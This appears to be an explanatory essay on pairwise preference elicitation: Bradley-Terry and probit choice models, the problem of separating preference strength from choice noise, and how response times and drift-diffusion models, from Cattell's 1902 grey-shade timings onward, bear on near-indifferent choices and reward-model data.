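# Response time and near-indifference in pairwise preference elicitation

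## What a single pairwise choice leaves out

Pairwise preference elicitation is a way of finding out what people value. An investigator shows someone many pairs of options, asks which option they prefer in each, and uses the answers to produce a ranking or a set of scores. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists applications from wine tasting and font selection to educational assessment and chess. AI developers also collect human comparisons of a language model's outputs and use them to fit a reward model, which scores new outputs to guide further training.

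Suppose Ana and Ben each see the same two summaries of a news article, A and B, and must say which is better. Ana clicks A after two seconds. Ben reads both summaries twice, moves the cursor back and forth, and clicks A after a minute and a half. The dataset records only "A over B" for each of them, which doesn't show how strongly they preferred A, or whether they preferred it at all. Perhaps Ana saw at once that B gets a name wrong, while Ben found the two about equally good. But Ana may also have clicked whichever summary was on the left, and Ben may have a firm opinion and read slowly.

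The strength of a preference, which a single choice doesn't show, matters when someone has to act on the answers under uncertainty. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) describe an AI system that must choose between a risky action, usually good but occasionally catastrophic, and a safe one with a mediocre result. For the same ranking of outcomes, the safe action is probably right if people only slightly prefer the good result to the mediocre one, but the gamble may be worth taking if they strongly prefer it.

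The two rows lack the *utility difference*, written d here, which is how much more one person values A than B. It is negative if they value B more, and its absolute value is the *preference strength*. The *choice noise* is the variation that makes the same person answer the same question differently on different occasions. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites experiments from 1969 to 2017 in which people who faced the same options repeatedly often chose differently. People may perceive the options imprecisely, or their tastes may change from day to day. A *near-indifferent choice* is a forced choice between options whose utility difference is small compared with this noise.

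### Two formulas for a noisy choice

Statisticians mostly use one of two formulas to connect d with the answer. Both contain a noise scale s, which measures the size of the choice noise.

The *probit likelihood* belongs to Thurstone's model. At the moment of choice each option has a momentary value, which varies normally around its usual level, and the person takes whichever is higher just then. The probability of choosing A is

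P(A over B) = Φ(d/s),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the noise scale as √(σ_A² + σ_B²), with σ_A and σ_B the standard deviations of the two momentary values. An option that people find hard to value therefore adds noise to every pair in which it appears.

The *Bradley-Terry likelihood* has the logistic function in place of the normal one:

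P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−d/s)).

Most presentations set s to 1 and leave it out. In either case, the analyst looks for the utilities that maximize the product of the probabilities of all the recorded answers. Neither formula includes response time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) adds it by using a drift-diffusion model, in which accumulating evidence produces both the choice and its timing. This model reduces to Bradley-Terry when the analyst discards the times.

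The two curves look different at first, but most of the difference is a matter of units.

| d/s | Probit | Bradley-Terry, same d/s | Bradley-Terry, d/s multiplied by 1.702 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 56.2% | 60.5% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 62.2% | 70.1% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 73.1% | 84.6% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 88.1% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 95.3% | 99.4% |

Camilli (1994), in *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory*, explains that the constant 1.702 minimizes the largest gap between the two curves. That gap stays below one percentage point. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice, and that people sometimes choose between them for convenience. Niederman (2025) chose the probit form for *Fullrank*, a tool for ranking one's own lists, because it made the Bayesian calculation easier. One of his examples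 is a person who prefers one food to another on only 80% of days. That person's d is 0.84 times the noise scale in the probit form and 1.39 times in the Bradley-Terry form, though the behaviour is the same.

The two formulas differ much only in the far tails. At d/s = 3, the person chooses the less valued option about once in 740 trials under the probit form and about once in 166 under the rescaled logistic. For near-indifferent choices, where d/s is near 0, the choice of formula hardly matters.

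### Small difference or large noise

Both formulas depend on d and s only through the ratio d/s, so choices on this pair cannot reveal d and s separately, no matter how many are recorded. Suppose Ana has d = 1 and s = 1, and Ben has d = 3 and s = 3. Ben's preference is three times as strong as Ana's and his noise is three times as large, but in the probit form each of them chooses A 84% of the time.

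Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, trace the problem to utility having no units, so multiplying every utility and the noise by the same positive number leaves every choice unchanged. (Adding the same number to every utility also leaves choices unchanged, so analysts commonly make the utilities sum to zero or fix one of them at zero, as the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes.) Setting s to 1 is a harmless convention for one person with steady noise, but it becomes a substantive assumption when the analyst applies the same s to several people or to very different kinds of pairs.

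People differ, for instance, in how far they respond to things the analyst left out of the model. An annotator who cares mostly about tone will look erratic to an analyst who measured only accuracy and length, and the fitted model will give that annotator small utility differences. Researchers have published several models that they claimed could separate such differences in noise from differences in taste. Hess and Train show that these models cannot do so, because the parameter meant to measure noise also captures anything else that makes a person's coefficients rise and fall together. The analyst can attribute a difference in consistency between Ana and Ben to strength of preference by assuming they have equal noise, or to noise by assuming they value the options equally. Bierlaire warns in *Derivation of the logit model* that a scale the data cannot identify still exists and matters when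 someone applies the model in a specific context.

Pooling answers from many people makes near-indifference even harder to identify. In another of Niederman's examples, three-quarters of human raters choose the same one of two language-model outputs. Every rater might waver and choose it three times in four, or three-quarters of them might always choose it and the rest never, in which case nobody is near-indifferent. With one answer per rater, the two situations produce the same data.

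Repeated choices by one person can show near-indifference, which means that the difference in utility between two options is small relative to the noise in the person's choices. Someone who chooses A about half the time is near-indifferent by this definition, provided that they are comparing the options. But the choices don't show whether the difference is small or the noise is large. Even the inference of near-indifference depends on assumptions about the noise, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that choices alone cannot verify the shape of its distribution, because nobody observes utility directly.

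### Where strength comes from when the data are only choices

One answer from one person is not enough to estimate even the ratio. The row "A over B" contributes a single factor P to the likelihood, and P keeps rising with the utility difference d. The best-fitting d is therefore infinite for both Ana and Ben.

*Resorting Media Ratings* describes a command-line tool that asks its user to compare films and series two at a time, accepts "better", "tied" or "worse", and fits a Bradley-Terry model. It doesn't record response times. In a sample session, the tool starts from old ratings of 23 titles, which it converts into comparisons. After three more answers, it puts the series *Monster* at about 23 on the utility scale, with a standard error of about 18,000. The error is so large because the titles still fall into three blocks, and no title from a lower block has beaten or tied with one from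 a higher block, so the data don't limit the gaps between blocks. Hamilton and colleagues state the condition that rules this out: however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other.

The most direct remedy is to ask the same person about the same pair n times. The share of A answers then estimates P, from which d/s can be calculated. But it takes about 100 repetitions to place a true 60% two standard errors away from an even split, and that figure assumes the person answers afresh each time rather than remembering the last answer.

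The other remedy is to use structure that many pairs share. If a person strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers A to B, then, as Kaufmann and colleagues observe, B must be better than C, even though the person was never asked to compare them. In the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, so odds of 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C give odds of 6 to 1 for A over C, or a probability of 86%. That figure is reliable only if the same utility scale underlies all three comparisons.

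Large datasets typically contain each comparison only once, so reward models depend almost entirely on shared structure to learn how strong a preference is. A neural network tends to give similar texts similar scores, so comparisons of similar texts act as rough repetitions of one another and keep the learned utility differences finite. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with known utilities and found that the sizes of the differences learned by an ordinary Bradley-Terry model correlated with the true sizes. But they call strength learned in this way indirect and potentially weak or noisy. If annotators only compare poems with poems and code with code, the data also give no basis for saying how much better a given poem is than a given program.

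### Four kinds of answer

All of this assumes that each click results from comparing the options. Often it does, and then the answer may be a *clear judgment*, where the utility difference is large relative to the noise, or a *hard judgment* between near-equals. Both are *deliberate evaluation*, which here means only that the person compared the options on their merits, however long that took.

Someone making an *arbitrary pick* does not weigh the options, because nothing seems to favour either, whereas someone making a hard judgment weighs them and finds them close. The philosopher Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of candies that you take to be identical. You would rather have one than none, but you have no reason to take any particular one. She quotes Leibniz: "In things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice". She and Sidney Morgenbesser had distinguished picking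 from choosing in an earlier paper. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* suggests that people pick a lot, in grocery stores and even in voting booths.

A *careless answer* does not depend on the options. Survey researchers have studied it most, usually in questionnaires rather than paired comparisons. *More than just noise* describes respondents who fail to read or adequately process an item, so that their answer does not reflect where they stand, and distinguishes this from biases such as social desirability. A person can answer carelessly on any pair, including one where they would have had a strong preference if they had paid attention.

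Repeating a question identifies the clear judgments, because the person gives the same answer nearly every time. It does much less to separate hard judgments, arbitrary picks and careless clicks, which can all come out near fifty-fifty, or all lean to one side if the person has a habit of clicking on the left (swapping the positions would expose that). An even split is good evidence that d is close to zero if it comes from hard judgments, but it is no evidence about d if it comes from careless clicks.

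Careless answers also distort the estimates for clear pairs. Suppose a person who pays attention chooses A 98% of the time, but one answer in five is a careless coip flip. The observed share of A falls to 88%. An analyst who fits the probit form without allowing for carelessness then mistakes a strong preference for a moderate one, estimating d/s at about 1.2 instead of the 2.05 implied by the attentive answers alone.

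### What a clock adds

*Response time* is the time from seeing the pair to answering. It is easy to record, and there are reasons to expect it to help. Choices between closer options tend to be slower as well as noisier. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues trace this pattern through experiments on numbers, colours and gambles. Careless respondents, by contrast, tend to answer quickly. Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues (2021) build on this assumption in *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, and *Careless responding detection revisited* cites earlier experiments in which response times separated careful from careless respondents very effectively.

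Only part of the measured time belongs to the decision, however. The usual equation, as in *dynConfiR*, a software package for models of choice and confidence, is

response time = decision time + non-decision time.

Non-decision time is the time people spend taking in the options before they decide and making the response afterwards. Researchers can lengthen it on purpose. *The diffusion model visualizer* reports experiments in which estimated non-decision time rose when people had to work all the keys with one finger or press the response key three times in a row. Researchers have mostly estimated non-decision time through a model, although Bompas, Sumner and Hedge (2024), in *Non-Decision Time*, propose a way to observe it directly in simple visual tasks.

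It is short in such tasks. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* estimates it at 0.29 seconds for people playing a repeated two-person game, and at 0.59 seconds in a version with more players, once they had got used to the task. But an annotator comparing two 200-word summaries can spend more than a minute just reading them, and that time varies with the length of the text and the speed of the reader. The equation also treats reading and deciding as separate stages, but Ben may have half made up his mind before he finished reading B.

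So Ana's two seconds could mean a clear judgment, an arbitrary pick or a careless click, and Ben's minute and a half could mean a hard judgment or just slow reading. The question is which of the four kinds of answer an analyst can tell apart by response time, and what else the analyst has to know or assume to do so.

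## 1900 to 1979: timed judgments, and choice models without time

Psychologists timed comparisons well before statisticians had a standard formula for them. They began with brightness, length and pitch, where an experimenter can measure the true difference between two items and compare it with the time an observer takes to notice it. Other researchers then built today's choice models from counts of answers alone. For decades, few people used both response times and answer counts.

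### Timing greys

James McKeen Cattell, an American psychologist who had studied in Wilhelm Wundt's laboratory at Leipzig, wanted a way to measure sensations. The usual method was to count how often an observer misjudged a small difference. Cattell (1902), in *The time of perception as a measure of differences in intensity*, objected that errors measure the observer's accuracy, not how large the difference feels. Asking people directly doesn't work either, because they cannot say with any certainty when the differences in two pairs are equal. But an experimenter can time how long they take to perceive each difference. Cattell reasoned that smaller differences take longer to perceive, so two differences that take equally long must be "equal for consciousness".

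He made 211 shades of grey by washing drawing paper with ink that he diluted drop by drop. For each trial he mounted two small squares side by side behind a screen, which a spring pulled away almost instantly. The observer responded with the right or left hand to show which square was brighter, and an electric clock recorded the time. The two observers were Cattell and one he calls X. Each figure below is the average of 100 measurements, in milliseconds.

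| Light reflected by the two squares | Cattell | X |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 231 | 243 |
| 100% and 50% | 282 | 283 |
| 100% and 75% | 311 | 317 |
| 75% and 50% | 274 | 293 |
| 50% and 25% | 268 | 285 |
| 50% and 0% | 240 | 246 |
| 25% and 0% | 239 | 263 |

When the square paired with white was light grey instead of black, Cattell's average time was 80 milliseconds longer and X's was 74 milliseconds longer. The squares' size and the hand movements were the same throughout, so non-decision time should have varied little from pair to pair. Nearly all of the increase was therefore in decision time. We cannot attribute Ben's minute and a half with the two summaries to the decision in the same way.

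Cattell took 239 milliseconds to judge a difference of 25 percentage points in light at the dark end of the scale and 311 at the bright end. He took this to mean that bright greys feel closer together than dark ones. But he and eight others had also sorted the whole set of greys by brightness, and their typical error was about 5.4 points among the brightest cards and only 1.2 among the darkest. The 25-point difference was thus about five times the typical error at the bright end and about twenty times at the dark end. Timing the answers still left it unclear whether the bright pairs were slow because their differences felt small (small d) or because people perceive bright greys less precisely (large s).

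The sorting also showed how much observers differ. The most accurate observer misplaced cards by about 6 places on average, and the least accurate by 11.5. Equal times from two people therefore need not mean equal differences. One application Cattell proposed avoids this problem by comparing times from the same person. Someone with normal colour vision takes about as long to tell red from green as yellow from blue, while someone with red-green colour-blindness takes much longer with red and green. He suggested that railways could use this to test their staff.

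These results are all averages, and single answers typically differed from their average by 10 to 20 milliseconds. If the typical deviation was 15 milliseconds and the times were roughly normal, one of Cattell's answers to the 100-and-50 pair would be slower than one of his answers to the harder 100-and-75 pair about one time in seven. His averages for the two easiest comparisons with black, 100 and 50, are only 9 milliseconds apart, so the order would reverse more than one time in three. The answers varied this much even though the observers were practised and repeated a single simple judgment.

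### From brightness to liking

Henmon (1906) took up Cattell's question in *The time of perception as a measure of differences in sensations*. Using lines, colours and tones, he too found that judgments slowed as the items became more alike. He also describes a study of musical sounds by Whipple, in which immediate judgments were usually both certain and correct, while those that needed a deliberate comparison were more often uncertain and wrong. But Whipple's observers judged their own speed by introspection, and an observer who feels sure may well remember the judgment as quick.

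Dashiell (1937), in *Affective Value-Distances as a Determinant of Esthetic Judgment-Times*, applied the method to liking instead of perception. He asked people which of two items they found more pleasing. As with perception, the choice took longer when the two items were closer in liking.

Cattell knew from a photometer how far apart two greys were, and he knew which answer was right. When people judge which of two items they like more, the experimenter has to infer the distance from their own answers, either a ranking or how often they choose each item, so any noise in those answers blurs the relation between distance and time.

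### Counting choices

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone based measurement on the variability that Cattell had regarded as mere inaccuracy. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* illustrates Thurstone's method with a person who compares the same two lights several times and gives varying answers. Thurstone ranked a light as brighter if the person chose it in more than half of the comparisons, and he used how far that share was from half to measure the distance between the two in brightness.

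Thurstone assumed that each item's momentary value is normally distributed, which leads to the probit formula. His general version allows each item its own spread and allows the two values to be correlated. It has more unknowns than can be estimated from the data, so analysts mostly used his simplest case, in which every item has the same spread and the values are uncorrelated. Cattell's greys would have violated the equal-spread assumption if the scale were physical light, because the errors were larger at the bright end. But Thurstone's scale is psychological, so he could stretch or shrink it until the spreads were equal.

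The data were proportions, which Thurstone allowed to come either from one observer who judged each pair many times or from a group in which each person judged each pair once. The group method was far more convenient. In a well-known application, he gave 266 students pairs drawn from 19 crimes and asked which crime was more serious. Students could do this with a printed form and a pencil, whereas Cattell had needed a spring-driven screen, a precision clock and a hundred trials per pair. Convenience was probably one reason why researchers stopped measuring time. Another was that Thurstone's model describes only the instant of judgment, so it makes no prediction about how long a judgment should take.

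Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, statisticians who worked on taste tests, derived the logistic formula differently in *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs* (1952). They gave each item a positive rating and made its chance of beating another item equal to its share of the two ratings' sum. An item rated 3 beats an item rated 1 three times in four. The logarithms of these ratings are the utilities in the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Bradley and Terry assumed only that the ratings stay fixed and that comparisons are independent, without modeling fluctuating sensations.

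Their model uses even less of the data than Thurstone's does. Given how many times each pair was compared, the likelihood depends only on each item's total number of wins, not on which opponents it beat, the order of the answers, or how quickly they came.

### An indifference point without a clock

Economists also wanted to measure preference strength. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to calculate a person's utility for money from the gambles to which the person is indifferent. But their theory assumes fixed preferences, and experimental subjects typically accept or reject a gamble without saying they are indifferent. Moscati notes that it isn't clear what behaviour would indicate indifference, or whether hesitating for long enough would count.

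The statistician Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, used Thurstone's frequencies instead. They called a person indifferent to a gamble if he accepted it half the time. They ran their experiment at Harvard in 1949 and published it in 1951 as *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*. Their subjects were ten undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen, who each began a session with a dollar. The experimenters showed the subject a card with a poker-dice hand and a prize, and told him the odds. He could refuse the bet or roll five dice to try to beat the hand. He won the prize if he beat it and lost 5 cents if he didn't. The experimenters repeated the offers over many sessions and varied the prize, because they thought people understood amounts of money better than probabilities.

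To turn an indifference point into a utility, set the utility of no change to 0 and that of losing 5 cents to −1. If p is the chance of winning and M the prize at which the subject accepts half the time, playing and refusing are worth the same, so

p·u(M) − (1 − p) = 0, and therefore u(M) = (1 − p)/p.

One of the hands gave a 33.2% chance, so its indifference prize had a utility of 2.01. For someone who valued money in proportion to its amount, that prize would be about 10 cents. The undergraduates tended to require more than a fair prize, and the guardsmen tended to accept less. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1950 that half of the offers were worse than a fair bet.

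Acceptance rose gradually with the prize, rather than switching from never to always at the indifference point. Mosteller and Nogee concluded that people are less consistent than von Neumann and Morgenstern had supposed. The gradual rise lets us measure choice noise in cents. Suppose a subject accepts 16% of the time at 8 cents, 50% at 10 cents and 84% at 12 cents. In the probit form, his noise scale is then 2 cents, so a 9-cent offer is half a noise scale below indifference. A choice between two summaries of a news article provides no such unit for the utility scale.

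Mosteller and Nogee also observed that choices between more equally liked options took longer, but they did not use response times to calculate utility. Response times might have helped them interpret the answers of one undergraduate, which were so erratic that they could not draw a curve for him. They could not tell from his acceptances alone whether he was weighing the bets with a great deal of noise or hardly looking at them.

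Near-indifference caused worse trouble in 1955, when the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes tried to measure seven music students' utilities for classical music records, using gambles with the records as prizes. According to Moscati, many of the choices formed cycles, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. He thinks the students probably found the records too similar. The cycles made it hard even to rank the records.

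### Time returns to preference

The psychologist William Petrusic combined the two kinds of data for gambles in *The relationship between stochastic and temporal dominance under an accuracy set* (1966). People chose repeatedly between two-outcome gambles presented in pairs, under instructions that stressed accuracy. In a second task, they said which gamble was riskier. In both tasks, they were faster on average when they gave their usual answer than when they gave the other one.

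That goes beyond the finding that people answer close pairs slowly, because it concerns which option the person chose as well as which pair they saw. If it holds within a single pair, a slow answer suggests that the person might usually choose the other option. But averages over many pairs would show some difference in time between usual and unusual answers even if time depended only on how close the options were. People rarely go against their usual choice when one option is clearly better, so most unusual answers come from close pairs, which take longer anyway.

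In Donald Jamieson and Petrusic's *Preference and the Time to Choose* (1977), choices again took longer when the options were more equally liked. Petrusic and Jamieson's *Relation between probability of preferential choice and time to choose* (1978) reported two experiments with 18 men, who compared lottery gambles, opinions and geometric forms. On the first round of choices, response time fell steadily as choice probability rose, so the men answered fastest on the pairs they answered most consistently. This remained true throughout for the gambles, which mattered to the men personally. For opinions and the appeal of the shapes, greater consistency no longer always meant a faster answer after practice.

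For unimportant choices, repetition itself changed the relation between closeness and response time, which makes it hard to use repetition and timing together. Perhaps the men came to remember their earlier answers, or stopped weighing shapes they had seen many times. Petrusic and Jamieson thought, however, that the times of the first choices could greatly help to predict a person's later choices. If they were right, the first answer is the most useful one to time.

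Consumer researchers took up the idea at about the same time. In *Response Time, Conflict, and Involvement in Brand Choice* (1979), Tyebjee treated a slow choice between two brands as a sign of conflict, which is greatest when the brands are about equally appealing. In another article that year, he proposed response time as a new measure for scaling brand preference, much as Cattell had proposed it for shades of grey.

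By then, psychologists knew that closer pairs take longer on average, at least when people meet them for the first time. They had published several models that covered both choice and time, including David LaBerge's recruitment theory of 1962. In a simple version of it, the chooser draws pieces of evidence one at a time, each favouring A or B, and stops when one option has collected three. If each piece favours A with probability 0.9, the chooser takes A 99% of the time after an average of 3.3 pieces. At 0.7 the figures are 84% and 3.9 pieces, and at 0.5 they are 50% and 4.1. A closer pair is always slower in this model, so it cannot produce the results for the opinions and shapes. Petrusic and Jamieson found that the other existing models failed too, although a modified version of LaBerge's could accommodate the results.

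The statisticians' models, by contrast, gave a usable likelihood for choices but did not predict response times. In 1979 an investigator with one slow answer could say that the pair was probably close, but had no agreed formula for estimating how close.

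## 1978 to 2010: one process that produces both the choice and its timing

A suitable formula already existed in research on memory. In *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, Ratcliff (1978) wanted to explain how people recognize recently seen words. In a typical experiment, participants studied 16 words, then saw them mixed with 16 new ones and said whether each had been on the list. Ratcliff wanted one model to predict how often participants were right, how long they took on average, and how their times were distributed. He used the *drift-diffusion model*, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two barriers. Its mathematics is not specific to memory, so other researchers could later apply it to preferences.

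### Evidence, drift and barriers

In the simplest version of the model, a person compares the test word with a remembered word one feature at a time, and a counter goes up by one for each match and down by one for each mismatch. The person answers "yes" if the counter reaches an upper barrier and "no" if it reaches a lower one. When Ben compares his two summaries, the counter would go up with each point in favour of A and down with each point in favour of B.

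Mathematicians call such a process a random walk. Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, trace this family of models to the sequential probability ratio test of the 1940s. In that test, a statistician collects observations one at a time and stops once they favour one of two hypotheses strongly enough. Psychologists had used random walks to model simple choices since 1960.

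In the version of LaBerge's recruitment theory described earlier, the chooser stops when there are three pieces of evidence for one option. In a random walk with barriers three steps from the start, the chooser stops only when one option is three pieces ahead, because a piece for B cancels a piece for A.

| Chance that each piece favours A | Stop at three pieces | Stop at a lead of three |
|---|---|---|
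| 0.9 | A 99% of the time, 3.3 pieces on average | A 99.9% of the time, 3.7 pieces |
| 0.7 | A 84% of the time, 3.9 pieces | A 93% of the time, 6.4 pieces |
| 0.5 | A 50% of the time, 4.1 pieces | A 50% of the time, 9.0 pieces |

Requiring a lead makes close pairs take much longer than easy ones. It also affects the shape of the response time distribution, which in real data has a long tail of slow answers. Ratcliff pointed out that models with separate counts lose this tail as the required count rises, while in a random walk the tail grows as the barriers move apart.

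The drift-diffusion model is the limit of a random walk as its steps become very small and very frequent. The evidence starts at 0, midway between barriers at +a for option A and −a for option B. It moves towards A at an average rate v, called the *drift*, while noise pushes it up and down. With unit noise and no barriers, the variance of the evidence would grow by 1 per unit of time. For Ratcliff, drift measured how well the test word matched a remembered one. In preference applications, it is the utility difference d, so it is positive if the person values A more and near 0 if the options are close in value.

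Ratcliff tested the model on how well people recognized words from different positions in the study list. People cannot know a word's position until they have retrieved it from memory, so they cannot move their barriers to suit it. Position can therefore affect only the drift. Ratcliff reproduced the changes in both accuracy and speed reasonably well by adjusting the drift alone.

In sessions where the study words appeared more slowly, people were more accurate but also took longer to answer, even though words they remembered better should have produced faster answers. Ratcliff suggested that people had moved their barriers between sessions. The same could happen with preferences. A difference in barriers is a likely explanation when a person is slower on Tuesday than on Monday, or slower than someone else, but an unlikely one when a person sees pairs in random order and answers some more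 slowly than others.

### The formulas for choice and time

We can derive the choice probability by drawing any path that the evidence might take from 0 to the barrier for A, then flipping it upside down. The flipped path reaches the barrier for B at the same moment. Without drift, the two paths would be equally likely. A drift of v makes the path to A exp(2av) times as likely as its mirror image. Since this holds for every such pair of paths, the odds of choosing A are exp(2av) to 1, and

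P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−2av)).

This is the Bradley-Terry likelihood with a noise scale of 1/(2a), as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also notes. A higher barrier makes a person's choices more consistent because random fluctuations in the evidence are less likely to reach it.

The mean decision time follows from the average final position of the evidence. This is a with probability P and −a with probability 1 − P, which averages to a(2P − 1), or a·tanh(av), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Evidence also moves by v per unit of time on average, so its average final position must equal v times the mean decision time. Therefore

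mean decision time = a·tanh(av)/v.

When v = 0, both sides of this calculation are zero, so it doesn't give the mean decision time, but we can find it from the variance. The evidence always stops at a distance a from the start, so its variance when it stops is a². The variance grows by 1 per unit of time, so the mean decision time is also a².

The table gives the results for a barrier of 1. The last column is the standard deviation of the decision time across answers to the same pair.

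| Drift v | Probability of choosing A | Mean decision time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Mean decision time barely differs between exact indifference and a slight preference. As v increases from 0 to 0.2, the probability of choosing A rises by ten percentage points, but the mean time falls by only about 1%. As before, about 100 repetitions are enough to place a 60% share two standard errors from an even split. It would take about 15,000 repetitions to place the mean time two standard errors below its value at exact indifference, even for an analyst who already knew the barrier and the non-decision time.

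When preferences are strong, response times show their strength far better than choices do. A person with v = 3 and a person with v = 4 both choose A almost every time, but the first takes a third longer on average. By the same two-standard-error test, telling them apart takes about 20 timed answers or roughly 2,000 untimed ones. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* gives the example of an online retailer whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. The skips don't show which products customers mildly dislike and which they can't stand, but the speed of the skips might.

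In this model, response time is therefore least informative about near-indifferent pairs, the ones for which it originally seemed useful. A slow answer can show that a preference is probably not strong, but not whether a weak preference is exactly zero or which option it favors.

### Caution and preference strength

Choices alone determine only av, the product of barrier and drift. Suppose Ana has a drift of 1 and a barrier of 1, while Ben has a drift of 0.5 and a barrier of 2. Each of them chooses A 88% of the time, but Ana's mean decision time is 0.76 and Ben's is 3.05, four times as long. With enough timed answers, an analyst could therefore tell that Ben has the weaker drift and is more cautious.

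Response times don't remove the problem of units, however. If Ben's drift, barrier and noise were each three times Ana's, the two would have the same choice probabilities and the same distribution of response times.

A single response time cannot separate caution from preference strength either. If a person with a drift of 1 hurries and halves the barrier from 1 to 0.5, the mean decision time drops from 0.76 to 0.23 and the share of A answers from 88% to 73%. An analyst who sees one typical fast answer and assumes a barrier of 1 would estimate a drift above 4, which implies the person almost never chooses B. Repeated choices would reveal the mistake, because the person would choose B about 27% of the time.

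### Slow and fast answers to the same pair

In the mirror-image argument, each path to A has a counterpart that reaches B at the same moment, so the odds in favor of A are exp(2av) to 1 among both fast and slow answers. With a drift of 1 and a barrier of 1, the person chooses A 88% of the time, whether the answer takes a tenth of a unit of time or three units.

A slow answer has more evidence behind it than a fast one, but the chosen option's total advantage is the same for both, because the person always stops when the evidence favours one option by exactly a. An answer is slow when the early evidence was mixed and the later evidence had to make up for that.

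In the basic model, then, how long a person takes on one occasion does not indicate whether they chose the option they usually choose from that pair.

Petrusic's finding that people gave their usual answers faster could still come from averaging over close and clear pairs, or from drift that varies between occasions. Suppose a person's drift is 2 on half the occasions, when they happen to notice what they like about A, and 0 on the other half, with a barrier of 1 on both. Nearly all their B answers come from the occasions with no drift, which are also slower. Their B answers therefore take 0.98 units of time on average and their A answers 0.66, even though A and B answers take equally long on each kind of occasion.

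Ratcliff included variation of this kind from the start, because people remember some words better than others. His predictions for errors were still uneven. For new words that people confidently but wrongly said they had studied, the model put the response time at the start of the test at about 1,200 milliseconds, when the real figure was about 830. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, later attributed the model's success with errors to variability in the decision process, which they tested in experiments on perception. (Some economic models make slow answers less accurate in another way, by having the barriers move closer together as time passes.)

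### Fixed deadlines and the probit formula

In everything so far, the person decides when to stop. Experimenters call this *free response*. They can also set a fixed deadline T and require an answer at exactly that moment. Ratcliff modelled this by letting the evidence accumulate without barriers and having the person choose whichever option it favours at the deadline. At time T, the evidence is normally distributed with mean vT and standard deviation √T, so

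P(A over B) = Φ(vT/√T) = Φ(v√T).

This is the probit likelihood, with a noise scale of 1/√T. *Fundamental derivations from decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Townsend, 1992) shows that Thurstone's model is a special case of decision field theory in which the deliberation time is fixed. The same process of accumulating evidence therefore produces the Bradley-Terry formula if the person stops when the evidence reaches a barrier, and the probit formula if they stop at a fixed time.

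As the first section showed, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point once the units match, so an analyst can rarely tell from choices alone which stopping rule people followed. The rule matters a great deal to an analyst who also has response times, because it determines what a longer time means.

Under a deadline, people choose more accurately when they have more time. A person with a drift of 0.2 chooses A 58% of the time at T = 1, 66% at T = 4 and 84% at T = 25. Because the experimenter sets the time, it is not evidence of how close the options are. Likewise, if Ben took a minute and a half because the website would not accept an answer sooner, his time is not evidence about his preference. Under free response with a steady barrier, people take longer on average when the options are closer, but their slower answers to any one pair are no more accurate than their faster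 ones.

Announcing a time limit does not create a fixed deadline. If annotators have two minutes per pair and usually answer within forty seconds, they are still choosing when to stop. The limit directly affects only their slowest answers, though it could also lead them to lower their barriers from the start.

Ratcliff also warned that sorting free responses by speed and comparing the accuracy of the fast and slow groups does not show how accurate people would have been if made to answer sooner or later. In his theory, the comparison reflects the distributions of response times for correct and wrong answers.

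Free response uses time more efficiently than a fixed response time. With a drift of 1 and a barrier of 1, a person who responds freely chooses A 88% of the time, after an average of 0.76 units. If the experimenter always stops them at 0.76 units, they choose A only 81% of the time, and they would need 1.39 units to reach 88%. Free response lets them stop early when the evidence quickly favours one option and continue when it is mixed. In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues examined six models of two-way choice and showed that all but one can be reduced to the drift-diffusion model. They describe this model as statistically optimal, meaning that it is the most accurate for a given speed and the fastest for a given accuracy.

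This argument describes how people should decide, which may not be how they do. It also depends on what they know beforehand. Someone who knows that every pair in a batch is close to a tie has little reason to spend long on any of them if the answers don't matter much.

### Decision field theory

Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, psychologists at Purdue and Indiana universities, applied the idea of accumulating evidence to preference. In their *decision field theory*, a person thinks about the possible consequences of each action, and their preference moves back and forth as they think. The person acts when the preference becomes strong enough to overcome an inhibition against acting, which serves as the barrier. *Decision Field Theory* (Busemeyer and Townsend, 1993) uses the theory to explain several regularities that a fixed ranking of the options cannot explain, including how preferences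 change under time pressure.

For example, a customer choosing between a familiar product and a new one starts out leaning towards the familiar one, so a hurried choice probably favours it. If the new product is better, the drift is towards it, and with more time the customer will probably choose it. A fast answer in this case mostly reflects the initial preference, not the difference in utility. Ana's two-second click could likewise come from a habit of initially favouring one kind of summary, even if she would judge the other better after reading both.

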